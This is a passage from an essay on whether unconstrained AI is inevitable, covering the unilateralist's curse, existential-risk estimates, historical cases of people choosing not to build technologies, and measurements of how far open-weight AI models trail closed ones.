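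- Agents can keep their own opinion but defer to the group in what they do, by following existing laws, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

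*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, draws on the second remedy to object to treating the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects all agents, since rational ones would allow for it. This is a fair correction to the theory, but to make that allowance, real developers would have to know roughly how many others face the same choice and expect them to be equally cautious. Deferring to the law can also fail, because national laws can move the problem up a level, so that the country with the most favourable view of the initiative allows it.

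Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critic's essay, bases its case against conformity on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember when acting alone turned out well and forget when it didn't. Even if the record of leaks and inventions is good, it is a weak guide to an irreversible action that could do enormous harm.

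The curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block something. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the member most pessimistic about it decides whether it passes. A treaty to limit AI that required every state's consent would have the same weakness. With so many states deciding, at least one is likely to refuse even a good agreement, for the same reason that at least one of many actors is likely to start a harmful project.

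### The apocalyptic residual

All these remedies depend on people who care about the common good, and not everyone does. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Punishment would deter most people, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterrable. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000. A randomly chosen person would be very unlikely to blow up a city, but there are so many people that many cities would be destroyed.

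Bostrom combines this residual with two weaknesses in how the world is governed. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and there is no reliable way to make states co-operate when their vital security interests are at stake. He calls these weaknesses, together with the wide range of human motives, the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This inevitability is conditional, because people could escape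 it by changing that condition. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. We do not know in advance how many people it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. If the technology let each person kill a million people, it would take many of them, but if each could kill two billion, one would be enough. A smaller residual prevents the devastation only if the number required lies between the residual's old size and its new one, which is unlikely when that number could be anything from one to many thousands.

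This reasoning applies once almost anyone can use the technology. Bostrom adds that when a technology is new and only specialists in certain laboratories can use it, screening those specialists could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years. Frontier AI is still at that stage because training a leading model takes so much money and so many chips.

A technology can also be dangerous when only people with ordinary motives have it. If a nuclear first strike could disarm the enemy safely, even a peaceful state might launch one for fear of being hit first. A race to build powerful AI is more like this than like the home-made bomb. It has few actors, each with a strong incentive, so n is small and p is large. Bostrom argues that in such cases it could help greatly if even a few powerful states became more peaceful.

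Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive such technologies would require much stronger global governance and policing that can intercept almost any attempt at mass destruction. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software watches the recordings for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The dangers of such a system would be severe, and Bostrom says he leaves them almost entirely aside. Still, his example shows that AI could make limits easier to enforce as well as harder.

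### Whether high risk is temporary

Bostrom also points out that a vulnerability can close, for example when protection against the technology becomes affordable. The hazard rate would then fall, and the event might never happen.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects something like this for humanity as a whole. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at one in six by 2100. But he thinks such a high risk cannot last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either bring it under control or destroy itself. This hypothetical period is usually called the "time of perils", according to *Time of perils*, an entry in a forum's reference pages. In a passage quoted in *What is existential security*, Ord says the risk has to become very low this century and then keep falling, so that the total over the whole future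 stays small, but it need not reach zero. This means H must have a small upper limit.

Ord's subject is broader than unconstrained AI, which somebody could build without causing a catastrophe. But both arguments depend on whether the yearly risks add up without limit. His reasoning supports the view that the period of high risk will end, but not that it will end well. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16 per cent.

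The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that if existential risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as a single century, so preventing a catastrophe now preserves relatively little. Reducing the risk is worth more if the danger is brief. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century after that, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. People who think both that the risk is high and that reducing it has enormous value must therefore assume a short dangerous period followed by a very large fall in risk.

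Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a fall in risk. One is that humanity will become wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord both hoped. Thorstad finds this too vague, and too weak where he can make it precise. For example, a united humanity would care about everyone's survival, not just one nation's. But India and China each contain over 15 per cent of the world's population, so for them unity would multiply the number of people to protect by less than seven. Even for a country with 5 per cent, the factor would be only twenty. Risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

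Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument one of the best. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while the dangers that worry people most, such as AI and engineered diseases, come from technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a method for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay. A comment under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's paper, adds that the result depends on safety research reducing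 risk exponentially and fast.

The third reason is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

These objections are good reasons not to be confident that the risk will fall, but they do not show that it will stay high. Thorstad's opponents need the risk to fall soon by several orders of magnitude, while someone who merely denies that unconstrained AI is inevitable needs much less. If the hazard halves every 50 years, the risk falls by only three-quarters in a century, yet the chance that the event never happens is almost one half. The burden of proof also differs, because anyone who says that the event is certain "given enough time" has to give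 a reason why the hazard will not fall fast enough. The lack of a proven way to lower it is not such a reason.

### Whether someone could stop the rest

In a footnote, Thorstad mentions but does not assess the idea that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. The first developer of very advanced AI might be able to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous version. A lasting international institution might do the same without a single ruler.

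Either would turn the problem into a race between two events. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone builds unconstrained AI and a 2 per cent chance that someone establishes an arrangement that prevents it for good. Unconstrained AI is then built only if it comes first, and the chance of that is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. It is more likely than not to be avoided, even though the yearly chance of it does not fall until the arrangement exists.

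The first developer would be a poor safeguard if its own system had no effective limits, because unconstrained AI would already exist even if the developer stopped everyone else. An institution, on the other hand, could collapse. If it held nine-tenths of the time and the hazard returned to 1 per cent a year whenever it lapsed, the average hazard would be about 0.1 per cent a year. H would still grow without limit, but the chance of the event would reach 50 per cent after about 700 years instead of 70. People would have the extra centuries to make the institution more durable, and if its lapses became rare fast enough, the event might never happen.

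## Technologies that people chose not to build

Historical evidence can help answer whether people can keep a yearly risk low for generations. If nobody had ever given up a feasible and useful technology, it would be reasonable to assume that someone will always go ahead with AI. Two research projects have collected cases of apparent technological restraint, where people decided to delay, abandon or never build a technology that seemed feasible and useful.

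### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who worked on AI governance at the University of Cambridge, compiled the longer list, which he describes as about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it, or dropped it after developing it. Some acted alone, some by agreement, and some because outsiders forced them to. He rated each case for how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons transfer to AGI. He says that the ratings are subjective, the list is preliminary, and many entries need much more analysis.

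*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, covers about twenty technologies that were never built or were long delayed. Some of these cases were plainly decisions. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up work on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. In other cases, nobody decided against the technology. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom, apparently because nobody thought of it before 1733. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had banned them. The sawmills suggest that a law can stop a technology, since the belief that one existed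 was enough, but the shuttle is not evidence that people can resist a technology they want.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because it would harm other people. This excludes, for example, a weapon that an army dropped because it endangered the army's own troops. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then answer a set of questions about the promising ones.

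By 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts had investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, such as by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen more cases, from airships to fracking, that the group has not investigated. It estimates the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and puts the cost of not holding challenge trials for covid-19 vaccines in the same range, plus at least 100,000 lives.

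These sums are large, but it is unclear whether anyone could have collected them. Rick Korzekwa, who summarized the three cases in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), thinks this uncertainty is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, an earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned Pfizer any more money.

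### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told a press conference that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Four countries had nuclear weapons at the time. More than sixty years later, nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them.

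According to Maas's essay, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. One reason is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both take large, conspicuous plants to make. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, encouraged states without the bomb to accept inspections by promising them help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. The United States also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressured South Korea and Taiwan when they showed an interest in building bombs.

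South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six in secret, and F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme soon after he became president in 1989. Engineers took the bombs apart, South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the programme in 1993. When he made the decision, the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where they had fought South African forces, so the bombs had lost most of their purpose. Many historians also suspect that the white government did not want its successor to inherit them. South Africa still chose to disarm, but it did so when it had unusually little reason to keep the bombs.

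In 1946 the United States proposed a more ambitious form of restraint, the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons AI researchers draw from nuclear history, reports that most of them treat the plan as a warning. One group argues that rivals will never find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead, as this one threatened to. Others point out that great powers were at least seriously discussing how to avoid an arms race, which rarely happens.

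The bomb therefore spread far more slowly than Kennedy feared, but nobody prevented it from being built, and none of the largest nuclear powers has given it up. The slow spread is a good result if the danger grows with the number of owners, but restraint would have failed in 1945 if one owner were enough for disaster.

### Biological weapons

Bill Joy's model was President Richard Nixon's decision in November 1969 to renounce biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Almost every state has joined it, and no government openly has a biological weapons programme.

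Biological weapons were fairly easy for the United States to give up. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the army that releases them, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for an ordinary pharmaceutical organisation and employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had no proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

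The convention had no inspectors who could have found it, and still has none. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch violations. The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, so an inspector may see nothing wrong.

The ban has probably done a lot of good, since dozens of countries could have built such weapons and very few seem to have tried. But it did not stop the state with the most resources to break it, and for well over a decade nobody could prove that it had failed.

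### Cloning and heritable gene editing

When Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, many people expected a cloned human to follow within a few years. Nobody is known to have produced one. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed in December 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Nineteen European countries signed an agreement against human reproductive cloning in January 1998, and many other countries have since banned it, though the United States has no federal law against it.

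It is hard to say how much of this was restraint, because the law, medical ethics and weak demand all discouraged human cloning. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two live births from their more successful method. A doctor who tried the same with humans would cause many miscarriages and perhaps the deaths of newborns. Few people want a clone badly enough to risk that, especially when couples with fertility problems have better options.

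Editing an embryo's genes in a way the child can pass on to its own children is a harder test of restraint. After 2012, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, made such editing cheap enough for hundreds of laboratories. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Despite this, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child with edited genes was born the following year.

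He Jiankui's experiment was an example of the unilateralist's curse, because he went ahead when almost everyone else with the same tools had held back, judging it wrong or premature. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment, although a few American start-ups have been raising money since 2025 for research on embryo editing. The norm survived because the first violation affected three children and left everyone else time to react.

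### Nuclear power

Unlike the technologies discussed so far, which few people wanted to buy, nuclear power produces something everyone uses, and it is legal in most countries. Even so, no American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. AI Impacts estimates that holding back cost countries $1 billion to $10 billion a year and led to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, mostly from air pollution from coal-fired power stations.

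Korzekwa describes how opposition can slow a technology without a ban. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction were 20 per cent, three doublings would reduce the cost to 51 per cent of its original level, and ten would reduce it to 11 per cent. Nuclear reactors followed this pattern at first. From about 1970, regulation and protest made each plant more expensive, so companies built fewer, tried fewer designs and learned less about how to build them cheaply. Reactors then stayed expensive, which gave companies another reason not to order them. A technology in this position can remain expensive and little used even if its opponents lose interest.

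Regulators had little reason to break the cycle, because people blame them when a plant they approved goes wrong but rarely when a plant never opens. Accidents also strengthened the opposition. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the explosion at Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

Korzekwa says that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, and he thinks public support for the current rules is gravely mistaken. Regulation clearly contributed to the industry's troubles, but so did other causes. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had expected, interest rates rose sharply, and companies were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

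The restraint was also limited to some countries. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, China is building more of them than any other country, and in 2025 Belgium repealed its plan to abandon nuclear power. The countries that held back can still build reactors, but no longer do so cheaply. If Korzekwa is right about the lives lost, societies can hold back a technology even when they would have been better off using it.

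### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. It might grow unchecked, because immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria all work by fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules.

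Nobody can build a mirror-life organism yet. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years even if somebody were trying, and that no research group is known to be. Some groups used to work on it, and the European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, a few as recently as 2019.

In December 2024, a group of scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by academics in Singapore, several members of the group had seen creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. This is unusually good evidence that they were sincere, since they were arguing against their own research.

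In March 2026 a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks of mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. At the end of that month Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* for the research organisation RAND. They advise governments to start on laws and treaties now because these take so long, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. Scientists met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September. There is still no binding global ban, and rules about public funding do not apply to private laboratories.

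The hardest question is where a ban should begin, and scientists have not agreed on an answer. Mirror molecules are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. Other biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch, and this year a team at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Neither line of research aims at mirror life, but Ireland reports the worry that someone could combine them. The commentary from Singapore proposes closer scrutiny as a project gets nearer to an organism that can reproduce. This is sensible, but someone would still have to decide when a project has come too close.

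Mirror life is the best example of researchers recognising a danger before anyone could create it. It is a much weaker example of people resisting temptation, because hardly anyone would gain from a mirror bacterium, apart from the satisfaction of having made it, and the moratorium's supporters have not yet had to hold back from something they could make. Cara (2026) writes in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that many scientists expect people to know how to make it eventually.

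Norms among scientists can also collapse quickly. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering for decades until one prominent figure broke the taboo in 2006. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within about two years.

### How much the record proves

Readers of Maas's list have questioned whether some of the cases were restraint. His essay says electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, but lost it because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on an online version, found this deeply implausible. He argued that batteries were too weak, and that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader answered that culture and engineering cannot be neatly separated, because drivers had to start petrol cars with a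 hand crank, which people considered a man's job. Even if that is true, the decline of electric cars was not restraint if most drivers preferred the car that went further.

Listing weather control among the technologies people chose not to build can exaggerate the decision, which stopped its use in war but did not end the technology. Maas writes that treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. Maastricht University (2019) describes Zahar Koretsky's research on cloud seeding, which means spraying particles into clouds to make rain. Public anger at its use in the war led the American government to cut the funding, and by 2000 it was spending barely a million dollars a year. Yet in Koretsky's preliminary results, the cuts had little effect on small projects against drought.

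Maas thinks his list probably understates how often people hold back, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. Historians pay more attention to weapons that were built and treaties that failed than to cancelled proposals, and when they do notice a cancelled proposal, they may assume it would never have worked. Missing records can also mislead in the other direction, because a secret programme looks like restraint until someone exposes it. In 1980, for example, a researcher might well have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons. A list of successes is also not enough to calculate a success rate, which requires counting the attempts at restraint that failed.

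In one famous failure, Britain for decades banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting textile machines, yet other countries industrialised with British methods anyway. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that England failed to slow this spread in any meaningful way. It finds no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay technologies that transformed how people produce things. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is thin, because very few technologies have raised output so much. But if AI turns out to be one of them, textile machines may be a better guide than cloning to whether it can be stopped.

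Even the bans that have held have not been in place for long. A ban with a constant 1 per cent chance of breaking each year would probably last fifty years, then probably break within the following century. With a 6 per cent yearly chance, it would last fifty years about one time in twenty. Fifty years without a break therefore make a very fragile ban unlikely, but they don't show whether a ban is permanent or will probably fail within a few generations.

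Heninger accepts this limit. He thinks the history of roughly fifty-year pauses is useful evidence about a hundred-year pause, but not about a thousand-year one. He argues that an institution lasting that long would have to persuade each new generation that it was worth keeping, and he doubts that a police state would do this better than ordinary regulation.

### Whether inventions are easier to stop than copies

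Heninger also claims that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent proliferation. Most new work in an industry happens in a few places that have capital, skilled people, reliable laws and the prospect of profit. If strict rules break up one of these clusters, he says, the work usually doesn't move to another country, because clusters are hard to build. Copying an existing technology requires much less, because everyone knows that it works and what it is good for, and they can often obtain the design.

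His evidence includes covid-19 vaccines. Russia and China relaxed some rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but he thinks these were less effective because the best medical research had stayed in the West. The history of the bomb also shows how much copying helps. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and *Technically Lost*, a later essay by Maas, notes that the first American hydrogen bomb test in 1952 encouraged Soviet scientists by showing that such a bomb was possible.

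In the same essay, Maas looks for technologies that people have lost completely and never equaled since, and finds only one, an early electronic music machine. If inventions are almost never lost, the best time to stop a technology is before anyone builds it.

Maas's examples also weaken the idea that copying is easy, because much of what engineers know is never written down. American weapons scientists forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, and had to work it out again in the 2000s. NASA kept all the blueprints for the engines of its Saturn V moon rocket, but engineers who returned to the design in 2013 still had to redo almost all of it. Such skills can fade in little more than a decade after production stops. A country that steals a design may therefore need years to use it, and an industry that stops work for long enough may struggle to restart.

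The nuclear record poses another problem for Heninger's argument. Nobody prevented the invention of the bomb, which took the Manhattan Project about three years, but controls on its spread have kept the number of countries that own it below ten for eight decades. An invention can come too quickly or too secretly for anyone to regulate it. People also find it hard to agree on a ban before they have seen the danger, which is why the mirror-life warning was so unusual. Heninger's argument about clusters also works best when there is only one cluster, because if two rival countries each have a strong industry, strict rules in one leave the other free to continue.

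He is probably right about technologies that are easy to copy, but wrong about those that stay difficult even when the design is known. AI is hard to classify because it is both. Training a new frontier model is difficult, and a government that wants to prevent a more capable one is trying to stop an innovation. Once trained, the model is a file that can easily be copied. Sytsma (2026) concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. In the long run, he expects control to depend less on the models than on whatever else people need to do harm with them.

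### Where AI resembles these cases

Four features account for most of the differences between AI and the five cases:

| Technology | How easily others can copy it | Commercial demand | Harmless work that resembles it | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | With difficulty, even with the design | None | Civilian reactors and enrichment | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Biological weapons | Easily, once someone has the organism | None | Vaccines and medical research | None |
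| Cloning and heritable editing | Any skilled clinic might | Small | Fertility treatment, gene therapy | None |
| Nuclear power | Slowly, one plant at a time | Large | Not a secret in most countries | Money and specialised parts |
| Mirror life | It would copy itself | Almost none | Mirror-molecule drugs, synthetic cells | Rare expertise, for now |
| Frontier AI | Very easily, once the weights are out | Very large | Almost all other AI | Advanced chips |

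Chips are the reason to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Like enriched uranium, they come from a few suppliers, and training a leading model takes so many that the data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors who find an enrichment plant know roughly what it is for, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. The comparison may also become less useful over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that nobody knows at what point this would leave governments unable to restrain AI. If dangerous models ever needed only ordinary computers, we could learn very little from the history of uranium about how to restrain them.

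Biological weapons are the better comparison because they need no rare material, a small sample can become a large stock, and forbidden work is easy to hide behind legitimate work. The same would be true of a powerful model whose weights had leaked. The Soviet biological weapons programme is therefore a serious warning about any AI treaty that relies on promises, but it employed tens of thousands of people, and one of them eventually revealed it.

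Neither kind of weapon had customers, and Maas acknowledges that AI differs most from the successful cases in its commercial demand. He lists several conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: a long and uncertain path to the finished technology, nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. He finds these absent or weaker for AI, whose developers can sell each model while they work on the next.

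Nuclear power is the only one of the five that many companies wanted to sell, so it offers the most hope to people who want to slow AI by regulation. Rules that limit where companies can use AI would reduce what they earn and learn from it, which might slow development as it did with reactors. Korzekwa is very uncertain about this, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems with little public use. Reactors also differ from AI in that they must be near the people they supply, who can vote against them, while a model can serve customers in other countries.

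He also worries about how much failure each technology allows. For somebody who fears nuclear waste, two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as bad as one, so stopping half of them achieves half the aim. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, regulation as strict as the rules on nuclear power would still not be enough. The norm against gene editing lasted less than three years after the summit's declaration, which suggests what to expect when many people have the tools and one breach is enough. That is a discouraging precedent for stopping every hobbyist from removing the controls from an open-weight model, but such a breach might also do limited harm and lead to stricter rules, as He Jiankui's did.

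Mirror life is the closest match to an AI system that nobody can control. In both cases the first success might be irreversible, and nobody has yet shown that success is possible. Biologists had an advantage over AI researchers because they could renounce the dangerous organism and keep most of the useful molecules. AI developers would have to give up or delay something they expect to be worth a great deal of money, and they do not agree on which model would be the first that is too dangerous to build.

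## How fast AI capabilities spread

The second step of the inevitability argument is that the ability to build unconstrained AI spreads to more and more actors. Because weights are easy to copy, a capability becomes available to almost everyone once an open-weight model has it. Several groups have measured how long this spread takes.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated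 them from many random resamples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This standard is lenient, and the lag would have been six months if they had required a higher score outright. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American developer Anthropic, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Lags measured on release day therefore make open-weight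 models look more up to date than they usually are.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the lag on this measure would roughly double, from three months to six. The lag depends on the decisions of a few companies as well as on technical progress, although only one of them needs to keep publishing for it to stay short.

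Tests that developers cannot prepare for show a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. It used a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

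1/(1 + exp(δ − θ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models that were only two months old. On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78.

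*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, also compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be an error, because private testers often rent open-weight models from outside companies, which may run them badly. Epoch still thinks its estimate may be too short, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed companies do not always release their best models.

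Open-weight models probably trail the best closed models by three to eight months in general ability. The lag used to be longer for some advances. According to the forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek-R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model and did not quite match it.

### Hacking ability

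An average can hide large differences between skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the lag for hacking in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older on that test.

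AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and said the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

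The next open-weight model did not match it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, also from July, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so about 20 times. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability, so it was much weaker at hacking than its overall score suggests. Yet it completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, which only a few closed models had done before. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company should be harder to attack.

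Z.ai released GLM-5.3 soon afterwards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, the model was better than two leading American models at finding known flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an independent October analysis for Epoch, found that GLM-5.3 only matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

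### Running a model at home

Not everyone who can download a model's weights can run it. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, and holding it in memory would require 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent suitable machines, but a hobbyist would need a smaller model.

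In an August 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Somala and Emberson compared the test scores of models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards with those of earlier frontier models. They found that the small models caught up within a year. The estimate is now more than a year old. Small models may also be especially well tuned to familiar tests, so the lag in everyday use could be longer.

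### Why capabilities spread and concentrate together

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* how gains in compute efficiency can help both leading developers and everyone else. As chips get cheaper and researchers find training methods that need less compute, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. More actors can then afford that level (the "access effect"), and each actor can get better performance from the same budget (the "performance effect"). The companies with the most compute therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

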